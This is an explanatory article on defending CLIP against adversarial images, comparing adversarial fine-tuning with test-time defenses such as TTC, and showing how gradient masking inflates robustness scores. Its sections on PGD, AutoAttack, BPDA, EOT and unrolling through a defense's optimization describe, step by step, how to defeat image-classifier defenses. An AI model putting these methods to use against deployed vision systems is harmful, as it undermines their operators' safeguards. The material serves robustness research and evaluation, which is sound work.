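# Test-time and training-free defenses for CLIP against adversarial images, and how they fare when the attacker knows the defense

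## How does CLIP classify images, and what does a small perturbation do to it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. It scores how well an image matches a piece of text, which lets it sort photographs into categories it was never trained to recognize. Like nearly all neural networks, CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers first responded by retraining CLIP on such images. Since 2025, many have instead left the model unchanged and tried to counteract the alteration when an image comes in, at test time. How well these defenses work depends heavily on what the attacker knows about them, and most of the headline scores assume an attacker who does not know there is a defense.

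### Zero-shot classification

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two neural networks that each output a list of numbers called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs to adjust both encoders so that each image's embedding was similar to that of its own caption but not to those of the other captions in the batch.

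Classification reuses this matching. Suppose someone wants to sort pictures into cats, dogs and cars. They write one prompt per class, usually "a photo of a cat" and so on. The text encoder turns each prompt tᵢ into an embedding g(tᵢ), the image encoder turns the picture x into f(x), and a cosine similarity compares them:

sᵢ = f(x) · g(tᵢ) / ( ‖f(x)‖ ‖g(tᵢ)‖ )

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities, with a constant τ, the temperature, that sets how sharply it separates them:

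pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Suppose a picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.27 to "cat", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.18 to "car". CLIP multiplies these by a factor 1/τ, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100 during training. At that cap the scores are 27, 25 and 18, which give probabilities of 88.1%, 11.9% and 0.01%, so CLIP answers "cat". If a perturbation lowers the cat similarity by 0.03 to 0.24 and raises the dog similarity by 0.01 to 0.26, the answer changes to "dog", also with a probability of 88.1%.

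Gaps this narrow may partly explain why a small perturbation can change CLIP's prediction. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025), a review of eight defense papers, describes a finding that CLIP's text embeddings for different classes lie close together, which leaves thin boundaries between the classes.

The procedure is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task. New classes only need new prompts. The best of the original models reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 categories, matching a standard network (ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled photographs. Using the template "a photo of a" instead of bare class names added 1.3 points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Work on defenses often uses a smaller image encoder, ViT-B/32, which has lower starting scores. *Adversarial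 Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) uses it for a survey comparison.

### How an attack finds the perturbation

The attacker takes an image x of class c and looks for a perturbation δ, a small number to add to each pixel value, that makes the classification loss L as large as possible:

maximize L(x + δ, c), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. In the example above it is 0.13 for the clean cat picture and 2.13 after the flip. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Intensity has 255 steps, so ε = 1/255 lets each value change by at most one step and ε = 4/255 by at most four. An input of 224 × 224 pixels with three color channels has 150,528 such values.

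Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, working back from the similarities through the image encoder to the pixels, and then moves every value one step in the harmful direction:

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, c)) )

Here η is the step size, the sign keeps only the direction of each derivative, and P brings any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel value of 120 can climb to 124, and a fifth step up to 125 ends at 124 again. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that stuck.)

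Such tiny changes can affect the classification because their effects add up across the image. To a first approximation, the change in the loss is the sum, over all 150,528 pixel values, of the derivative times the change in that value. The attacker chooses the sign of each change so that every term increases the loss. Random noise of the same size has random signs, so most of its contributions cancel. If all the derivatives had the same magnitude, the attacker's perturbation would change the loss about √150,528, or 388, times as much as typical noise does.

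CLIP is far more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), which introduced a defense called test-time counterattack (TTC), tested CLIP on 16 datasets ranging from everyday objects to satellite images. Average accuracy was 61.51% on unattacked images and 61.61% with random noise of up to 4/255. Ten steps of PGD reduced it to 2.70% at 1/255 and 0.09% at 4/255. On pictures of pet breeds, accuracy fell from 87.44% to 1.04% at 1/255. The few datasets that kept some accuracy, such as Caltech101 with 14.67%, have common and easily separated objects.

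Accuracy was as high as 2.70% partly because the attack was short. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) ran a stronger attack, AutoAttack, at the same 1/255 on 14 datasets, and undefended CLIP's accuracy fell from 62.03% on clean images to 0.05%, which is practically no robustness.

### What robust accuracy counts

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly both before and after a specific attack with a given perturbation budget. A correctly classified image counts as robust if the attack fails, even if another perturbation within the budget would have worked. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower it.

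*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how loose this bound can be. PGD with a fixed step size can stall, and the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes when a model is very confident in its prediction. The paper introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack found less robustness than the original papers had reported in all cases but one, and more than 10 percentage points less in 13 cases.

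AutoAttack has limits that matter for test-time defenses. Croce and Hein had to modify it for models with a random component. They averaged each gradient over 20 runs and dropped FAB, because its perturbations barely cross the decision boundary and a little randomness undoes them. They also didn't design AutoAttack for systems that run their own optimization on each image, and they proposed it as a minimal test.

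A robust accuracy also applies only to the perturbation budget and the kind of change it was measured with, so it doesn't cover rotating the picture or pasting a sticker on it. And it can make a model that ignores the image look better than it is. In PCAM, one of the 16 datasets, the task is to decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumor, so a model that always gives the same answer is right about half the time, and no perturbation can change that. Plain CLIP gets 52.02% on clean PCAM images, which is close to guessing.

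### Retraining CLIP, and what it costs

The standard defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as a min-max problem, in which an inner step finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss for each training image and an outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

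min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, c; θ) ]

When applied to CLIP's image encoder, this is called adversarial fine-tuning. Most later papers use three such methods as baselines, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE. TeCoA pulls the embedding of an attacked image toward the text embedding of its correct class and away from those of the other classes. PMG-AFT adds a penalty when the fine-tuned model's class probabilities differ from those of a frozen copy of the original CLIP. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one.

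Xing and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, using two-step PGD at 1/255. They tested them on the same 16 datasets, which the models had not trained on. All figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Model | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.51 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned on clean images | 55.80 | 2.91 | 0.96 |
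| TeCoA | 40.25 | 26.54 | 6.51 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30 | 28.76 | 7.03 |
| FARE | 51.02 | 20.00 | 1.50 |

TeCoA raises robust accuracy by about 24 points but lowers clean accuracy by 21. Clean accuracy falls much further on some datasets, such as from 83.88% to 29.98% on photographs of food. On Tiny-ImageNet itself it rose from 57.64% to 70.86%, so the model had fitted its training set and become worse on other data. Fine-tuning on ordinary images already lowers clean accuracy by almost 6 points, so the attacked training images account for most of the loss but not all. Xing and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned encoders respond far less to small pixel changes of any kind. This plausibly explains both the gain in robustness and the loss of clean accuracy, since telling one dish or car model from another depends on fine visual detail.

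FARE keeps more clean accuracy than TeCoA but gains less robust accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy is smaller than it looks, because about 30% of it comes from PCAM, where TeCoA scores 48.24% under attack and 49.96% on clean images.

The robustness gained from fine-tuning persists under stronger attacks. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that the fine-tuning method TeCoA averaged 26.55% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 1/255, across 16 datasets including Tiny-ImageNet.

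This loss of clean accuracy is the main argument for leaving the weights alone, and its size depends heavily on the training recipe. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, reports clean zero-shot accuracy close to the original CLIP's at 1/255, as well as a TeCoA model clearly better than the one its inventors released. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA improved because of ten attack steps instead of two, a different optimizer and fewer passes over the data. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, FARE loses under 3 points of clean accuracy, falling from 62.03% to 59.45%. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports 56.01% clean accuracy for one variant of its method after training on Tiny-ImageNet and 63.69% after training on the full ImageNet, though the two averages may not cover quite the same datasets. The 21-point loss therefore reflects one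 common setup, and a defense that beats only those baselines has beaten weak ones.

There are still other reasons to freeze the weights. Fine-tuning requires generating attacks throughout training, and anyone who uses one CLIP encoder for many tasks has to check each task again afterwards. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the aim of test-time work as robustness without modifying the model or training it further.

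### What the attacker knows

When a model is defended by fine-tuning, the defense is in its weights, so an attacker who has the weights has the whole system. A test-time defense adds steps outside the weights, so it matters which parts of the system the attacker can use.

A query-only attacker has no access to the model's weights. They can send images to the system and learn from its answers, as Square Attack does, or compute an attack on another model and hope it transfers.

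A defense-unaware attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but does not know what happens to the image afterwards. Xing and colleagues assume this attacker for their main results, which is realistic insofar as OpenAI published the weights. The attacker is weaker than this access suggests, because the attack is computed against plain CLIP and never tested on the defended system. For the defender, it is a transfer attack from a closely related model. An attacker who can only query the defended system can still observe its answers over many queries.

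In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the weights and every test-time step, and designs the attack against the whole system. Security researchers have long treated this as the attack that matters when judging a defense. The evaluation checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes two basic requirements: the threat model must assume the attacker knows the defense, and attacks must have access to all of it, end to end. Terms such as "white-box" are ambiguous about what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticized the use of the same word for different assumptions. An attack on CLIP that doesn't account for the defense is "white-box" only with respect to the undefended model.

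In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined a range of image classifiers that optimize at test time. None was significantly more robust than its underlying static model, and some were less robust. Part of the usual explanation is gradient masking, where an attack fails because it lacks usable gradients, even though harmful perturbations still exist.

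The fine-tuning results in the table are not directly comparable with the same paper's scores for test-time defenses, because the attacker had full knowledge of the fine-tuned models but not of the test-time defenses.

### Where a defense can act with the weights frozen

Between the incoming image and the final answer there are four places to intervene.

| Place | What the defense does | Examples | Optimization for each image |
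|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Changes the pixels before CLIP encodes them | Random noise, low-pass filter | None |
| Image | Searches for a new perturbation to offset the attack | TTC, Hedge Defense | Gradient steps through the encoder |
| Prompt | Tunes extra inputs to the encoders | R-TPT (text prompt), TAPT (text and image prompts) | Gradient steps on the prompt |
| Embedding | Moves the image embedding toward where clean ones lie | CLIPure | Gradient steps on the embedding |
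| Embedding | Projects the embedding onto the space that the class prompts span | A component of COLA | None for the projection |
| Aggregation | Classifies several crops and flips and combines the results | Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) | None |

A defense can act in more than one of these places. R-TPT, for example, tunes a prompt and then combines several views of the image, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

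Names in this field can be misleading about the last column. Fu divides test-time methods into "test-time adaptation", which updates prompts, and "training-free" defenses, which change the image or its embedding, and puts TTC in the second group. TTC changes none of CLIP's parameters, so the label is defensible, but it takes two gradient steps on every image it flags as suspicious in the standard setting, and five against attacks at 4/255. Only noise, filters, fixed projections and averaging over views use no optimization.

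Test-time defenses make CLIP slower to classify each image. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) timed several of them on one graphics card. Plain CLIP took 3.4 milliseconds per image, TTE 5.4, TTC 35 and R-TPT 176, which is about 52 times as long as plain CLIP. A fine-tuned encoder of the same size runs as fast as plain CLIP because all of its extra computation happens during training.

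## How can a defense look robust when only the attack has failed?

In gradient masking, the gradient that an attack follows is missing, noisy or wrong, so the attack can fail on an image where a better attack would succeed. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, contrasts this with real robustness, where the defense moves the decision boundary farther from the image, so a perturbation has to be larger to cross it. Masking leaves the boundary where it was and makes the gradient point somewhere else.

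Gomes tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network had trained on adversarial examples made with a single large gradient step. It classified 71.0% of clean images correctly and 77.0% of images attacked with a single step at 8/255, so the attack seemed to improve its accuracy. PGD with 25 steps at the same budget reduced its accuracy to 0%. In such networks, the loss rises steeply right next to the image and then drops again, so one large step jumps over the harmful region. Training alone produced this effect, without any component built in to hide the gradient.

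Masking can also be partial. The defense Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 but only 39.0% under AutoAttack, so at least 34.5 points of the PGD figure came from the attack's weakness.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three forms of masking that follow from how a defense works.

- **Shattered gradients** are nonexistent or incorrect. They come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical instability.
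- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense. If it resizes each image at random, the gradient for one random size may be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. The derivative of a chain is the product of the derivatives of its steps, so twenty steps with a derivative of 0.5 give about one millionth, and twenty with 1.5 give more than 3,000.

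The paper examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that were presented as robust to attackers with full knowledge but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven of them relied on one of these effects. New attacks broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defenses were used without additional adversarial training. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy. The remaining two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

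These results are eight years old and concern other models, but defenses for CLIP have reused some of the same methods, including adding random noise and purifying the image before classification. The techniques that broke the older defenses are still the standard ones.

### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles shattered gradients. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before CLIP encodes the image. A value of 118 becomes 112, and so do 117 and 119. A tiny change in the input therefore changes nothing in the output, the derivative is zero, and PGD stays where it is. With BPDA, the attacker does the following at each step:

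1. Run the image through the whole defense, including the rounding, and compute the loss.
2. Work back from the loss through CLIP to the rounded image, which gives a derivative for each rounded pixel value.
3. Apply these derivatives to the original pixels, as if the rounding had left the image unchanged.

If r is the rounding and L(·) is CLIP's loss for a given image, the approximation is

∇ₓ L(r(x)) ≈ ∇L, evaluated at r(x)

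Suppose raising the pixel's value increases the loss. With a budget of 4/255, the attack raises it from 118 to 122, which the defense rounds to 128. Without the attack, CLIP would have received 112, so in this case the defense enlarges the perturbation from 4 to 16.

Treating a step as if it changed nothing works when its output resembles its input, as with compression or denoising. Other steps need a different approximation. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. BPDA used the encoding itself on the forward pass and a smooth ramp in its place on the backward pass. This reduced the accuracy of a network with the encoding but no adversarial training from a reported 50% to 0%, at a budget of about 8/255.

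BPDA uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. When the attackers also used it on the forward pass, they were in effect attacking a different model, and the attack became far weaker or useless. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD because its gradients are only approximate.

### Averaging over random draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness. The attacker tries to increase the average loss over everything the defense might do to the image. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw k random versions t₁(x), …, tₖ(x) of the image, compute a gradient for each and take one PGD step along their mean:

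ḡ = (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

The next step uses fresh draws. Averaging k independent draws divides the noise by √k, so 20 draws reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. Suppose the true derivative for a pixel is 0.1 and the noise in each draw follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single draw has the wrong sign 37% of the time. Averaging 20 draws lowers the standard deviation to 0.067 and gives the wrong sign only 7% of the time, but each step takes 20 times as much computation.

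One of the seven defenses randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its designers dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack they tried left 32.8% accuracy, but EOT reduced it to 0.0%, even when an attack had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten to count as successful.

The number of draws EOT needs depends on the defense. Ten were enough against a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a defense that combines predictions from noisy copies of the image. There, the attack improved with up to about 100 draws and showed no consistent improvement after that. An evaluation that uses EOT with only a few draws can therefore still overestimate robustness.

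### The gradient through a defense that optimizes

Defenses such as TTC, R-TPT and CLIPure run their own gradient steps on an incoming image, prompt or embedding. Attacking them means optimizing an input to another optimization. One step is enough to show the difficulty. The defense starts from the attacked input z₀ and takes a step of size η to reduce an objective g of its own:

z₁ = z₀ − η∇g(z₀)

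CLIP classifies z₁, but the attacker can only change z₀. A change in z₀ affects z₁ directly, and it also affects the correction, because ∇g has a different value at the new point. The derivative has to include both effects:

∂z₁/∂z₀ = I − ηH

Here I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g at z₀. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

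∇L with respect to z₀ = (I − ηH) · ∇L(z₁)

With several steps, the single factor becomes a product of such matrices, one for each step. Unrolling means differentiating through all of them.

A default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, leaves the Hessian out of the attack (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026, *TARO*). When the defense computes ∇g, PyTorch by default returns the values without a record of how they depend on z₀. The attack then treats the correction as a constant, so the term −ηH disappears and only I remains. The code runs without an error message and looks like an attack on the full system. Setting the option create_graph to true keeps the record. *TARO* attributes CLIPure's high published scores to this omission.

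The effect is easiest to see with a single number instead of an image. Let g(z) = 0.75z² and η = 1, so ηH = 1.5. The defense computes z₁ = z₀ − 1.5z₀ = −0.5z₀. An input of 2 becomes −1 and an input of 2.2 becomes −1.1, so raising the input lowers the output.

| | Derivative of z₁ with respect to z₀ | If the loss rises with z₁, the attack should |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | lower z₀ |
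| Inner gradient treated as a constant | +1 | raise z₀ |

PGD uses only the sign of the derivative, so when that sign is wrong at every step, every step moves the wrong way. The defense then looks robust, although a step in the opposite direction would have increased the loss.

A value of 1.5 is plausible because gradient descent on this objective converges whenever ηH lies between 0 and 2, although above 1 it overshoots the minimum at each step. When ηH is below 1, the detached derivative has the right sign but the wrong size. When ηH is above 1, the correct sign depends on the number of steps. With ηH = 1.5, the correct derivative is (−0.5)² = 0.25 after two steps and −0.125 after three. An image has many directions with different curvature, so the detached gradient can have the right sign in some directions and the wrong sign in others.

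Leaving out the Hessian can therefore be a reasonable choice. It amounts to BPDA with the identity as the approximation, which attackers often use on purpose. But the approximation can fail, so a failed attack doesn't by itself show that the defense is robust.

Keeping the full record does not always help either. Many defenses move by the sign of the gradient, as PGD does. The sign's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so exact differentiation again gives the identity matrix I. The gradient is then shattered, and the attacker needs a smooth approximation of the sign or an attack that uses no gradients.

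EOT cannot repair a detached gradient, because averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the correct derivative is −0.5 and the detached one is +1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the correct negative sign about 16% of the time, but the average of 20 draws almost never does, so averaging more draws makes the attack more likely to step in the wrong direction.

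Wesego and Rooshenas's defense shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It cleans images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then passes them to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. One version kept 88.27% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD with 20 EOT draws, which approximated the cleaning process by one step. Under AutoAttack with the full process unrolled, it kept 71.09%. The second test also used a different attack and only 128 images, so unrolling may not explain the whole gap. Another version, which adds a model of the perturbations, scored about 87% in both tests.

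### Nine optimizing defenses under stronger attacks

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defenses that optimize or run other iterative computations at test time. The attacker knew the test-time steps and the weights of all networks, but not the random numbers a defense would draw. They mainly used APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, combined with BPDA or EOT where needed. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Static" is the same classifier without the test-time steps.

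| Defense | What it does at test time | Attack | Reported | Re-measured | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes features through a stabilizing differential equation | Transfer from the static model | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Closed-loop control (at 2/255) | Corrects the network's internal activations | APGD, BPDA | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Hedge Defense | Perturbs the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | Transfer, APGD, BPDA, EOT | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
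| Anti-adversary | Perturbs the image to raise confidence in the current answer | RayS | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| SOAP | Perturbs the image until two altered views agree | APGD, BPDA | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | Perturbs the image until a second network rates it as clean | APGD | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| AID-purifier | Does the same with a separately trained detector | APGD, BPDA | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
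| Natural supervision | Restores structure that altered views of an image share | APGD, BPDA, EOT | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| ADP | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | APGD, EOT | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

(For closed-loop control, 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues got when they repeated the original test. Its designers had reported about 50%.)

Robust accuracy fell by 5 to 52 points, and by more than half for four defenses. The comparison with the static models, in the last column, matters more. Five of the classifiers were already robust from adversarial training. The test-time steps improved none of them and lowered the robust accuracy of four by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The finding that no defense improved on its static model strictly applies only to these five. The other four started between 0% and 7.7% and improved, ADP the most (from 0.0% to 33.7%), but they still ended well below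 good adversarially trained classifiers.

Plain CLIP also starts with almost no robustness, so a test-time defense for it is in the same position as those four. Some improvement over undefended CLIP is plausible, but that wouldn't show that the defense can compete with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder.

Anti-adversary only makes the classifier more confident in the answer it already gives, so it cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one except through numerical error. But it also flattens the loss so much that PGD and attacks based on confidence scores stall. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, was equally effective against the defended and undefended classifiers. Attacks made on the static model were stronger still and left both at 63.7% accuracy.

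The paper that introduced closed-loop control argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradient of the defense's optimization was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues approximated that gradient by keeping the corrections fixed on the backward pass and differentiating only the final classification. With the same 20 steps of PGD, robust accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD lowered it to 5.6%. Against SOAP, they averaged the gradients at several intermediate stages of the purification, which pushes all of those stages toward a wrong answer.

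A test-time defense computes its correction from the attacked image, so an attacker who controls the image also has some control over the correction. The defense helps only if it limits what the attacker can do with that control, and a test whose attack doesn't account for the correction can't show whether the defense does this.

### When a stronger attack gives a higher score

Several of the nine papers computed attacks on the static classifier and then tested the defended one on the resulting images. In two of them, AutoAttack came out weaker than simpler attacks, even though it is an ensemble designed to be strong. Croce and colleagues traced this to AutoAttack returning the original image whenever it cannot fool the static model. If that model is already robust, most of the "attacked" images are therefore clean. For SODEF, robust accuracy was 60.9% on transferred AutoAttack images, but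 52.2% on APGD images that kept their perturbation whether or not it had fooled the static model.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports a related fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

AutoAttack fools plain CLIP on nearly every image, so it returns few clean ones. But once it finds a wrong answer, it does not go on to increase the model's confidence in that answer. The image may then lie just across the decision boundary, where a small test-time correction can move it back.

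*ReACT-CLIP* (August 2026) still tests its test-time defense with attacks computed on undefended CLIP, and it states this openly. It uses PGD with 10 steps, PGD with 100 steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack (which has a different loss) and AutoAttack. This variety guards against a score that depends on one weak optimizer or one loss. But none of the attacks takes account of the defense, so increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 can't show whether the defense masks gradients.

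Croce and colleagues recommend first testing the defense with attacks transferred from the static model, including perturbations that raised the static model's loss without changing its answer. Evaluators should then try attacks that need no gradients, such as Square Attack and RayS, and run APGD on the full defense with several losses and restarts. They should try more than one BPDA stand-in where gradients fail, and can handle randomness by using EOT or fixing the random seed at each attack step. An attack designed for the defense should do better than one that ignores it. In the original papers on AID-purifier and natural supervision, the adaptive attack did not, which suggests that it was faulty.

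Croce and colleagues also ask researchers to weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation it requires. The nine defenses took between 2 and 518 times as long as the static classifier. They suggest this could be a benefit, since a slow defense may force even more computation on the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but still succeeds. That seems right for robust accuracy, which measures whether a harmful perturbation exists. Computation time can still matter in practice if an attacker has to process many images.

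### Warning signs, and why their absence proves little

Masking often leaves traces in an evaluation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to find a harmful perturbation and should win.
- An attack that only queries the model does better than one with access to its gradients. The second attacker has all the information of the first.
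- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success. Such an attack can replace the whole picture, so it should always be able to change the answer.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

Some of these signs were already visible in the original papers. In SOAP's evaluation, a one-step attack was often stronger than PGD. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training seemed to keep 80% accuracy against an attack with full access to the model, but adversarial images made on another model reduced it to 67%. BPDA later reduced it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

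Many authors came to treat the list as a test, and took the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defense doesn't mask gradients. The list's authors had warned that it might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, provided a counterexample. They chose Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal activations and learns in training how strong the noise should be. It had passed all five checks. They trained networks with and without the noise, using adversarial training in both cases, and attacked them with ten-step PGD. These are the robust accuracies at 4/255 for one version of the defense, in percent:

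| Network | Without noise | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 50.94 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| DeiT-S, all 1,000 classes | 27.24 | 31.07 | 25.90 |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to raise the first network's accuracy by almost 10 points, but with 25 EOT draws per step, the noise lowers it by more than 6. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, budget and noise type, and in all of them PGD with EOT pushed the noisy network's accuracy below that of the network without noise.

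The checklist probably missed this because the noise weakens the gradient without making it useless. Iterative attacks still beat one-step attacks, and larger budgets still help, so the results follow the expected pattern, but with accuracy that is too high. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks but caution that even this may not catch every case. For example, it can miss a detached inner gradient.

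Other checks examine the attack more directly. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss over a small two-dimensional slice of the space around an image. With the defense running normally, the surface was full of spikes where a gradient search gets stuck. Switching off the randomness made it much smoother, and averaging over many draws also removed most of the large spikes. They also ran a unit test, which checks an attack on a problem with a known solution. They retrained the last layer of the defended classifier so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, which meant any failure would be due to the attack, not the defense. The attack from the defense's original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of the images.

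Pintor and colleagues automated part of this work with six indicators. One flags images whose loss changes by an average of 10% or more under tiny random changes to the input, which suggests the attack needs EOT. Another flags attacks whose loss was still improving when they stopped. A third flags attacks that fool the model they were computed on but not the defended target.

This third indicator is the most relevant to CLIP. A defense-unaware attack fools plain CLIP on almost every image, so nearly every image that the defended system then gets right would trigger the indicator. A defense that really worked would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show whether the defense is good or the attack was badly aimed. Finding out requires attacking the defended system itself. Pintor and colleagues note that this step is hard to automate, and that an evaluation can pass all six indicators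 and still miss a stronger attack.

A faulty attack can also make a defense look worse than it is. In an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report, the attack produced perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget allowed, because each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. For the corrected version, they saved the attacked images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original images and the original defense.

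## Does counterattacking the test image restore the right class?

Test-time counterattack (TTC) perturbs an incoming image to undo any perturbation an attacker may have added. Xing and colleagues present it as the first test-time defense for CLIP. It uses only CLIP's own image encoder and a few gradient steps, with no labels, training or second network. Several later defenses keep the counterattack but change how they search for the perturbation or when they apply it.

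### Moving the image away from its own embedding

The defender doesn't know the image's class or whether anyone has tampered with it, so the defense can't simply run the attack in reverse. All it has is the embedding f(x) of the image as it arrived. TTC uses f(x) as a fixed anchor and looks for a perturbation δ that moves the embedding as far from it as possible:

maximize ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, subject to |δ| ≤ 4/255 for every pixel value

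The double bars denote the L2 norm, which is the length of a vector. TTC's objective comes from an attack that *Robust CLIP* uses to make adversarial images without labels. If an attacker has moved the image's embedding to a wrong place, a second attack on the same image should move it away from there.

TTC's objective doesn't refer to the correct class. The counterattack only moves the test image's embedding away from its original position, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, most directions away from that point don't lead back to the clean image's embedding. TTC therefore works only if the directions in which the encoder reacts most strongly happen to lead back. This is plausible if the wrong class occupies a small region surrounded by the right class, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

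The size of the attack also matters. A counter-budget of 4/255 is more than enough to get back to the clean image after an attack at 1/255, but only just enough after an attack at 4/255, because a pixel value that the attack raised by four steps has to come down by the full four. The defender could use a larger budget, since the counterattack doesn't have to be invisible, but Xing and colleagues kept it small to match earlier work.

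TTC searches with PGD, starting from random noise δ₀ within the budget. It can't start from zero, where the distance is at its minimum and has no usable gradient. It takes two steps by default and five against attacks at 4/255. The final perturbation is a weighted average of the starting noise and the result of each step, with weights

wⱼ = exp(βj) / Σᵢ exp(βi), for j = 0, 1, …, N

where N is the number of steps and β is 2. With two steps, the starting noise gets a weight of 1.6%, the first step 11.7% and the second 86.7%, so the last step dominates. The weighting has a modest effect. With β at 0.5, average robust accuracy at 1/255 is 35.10%, compared with 39.17% at the default and 39.65% at 3.

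### False stability and the threshold

A counterattack on a clean image moves its embedding away from the right place. TTC therefore first checks whether the image looks suspicious, by measuring how far the starting noise n moves the embedding relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

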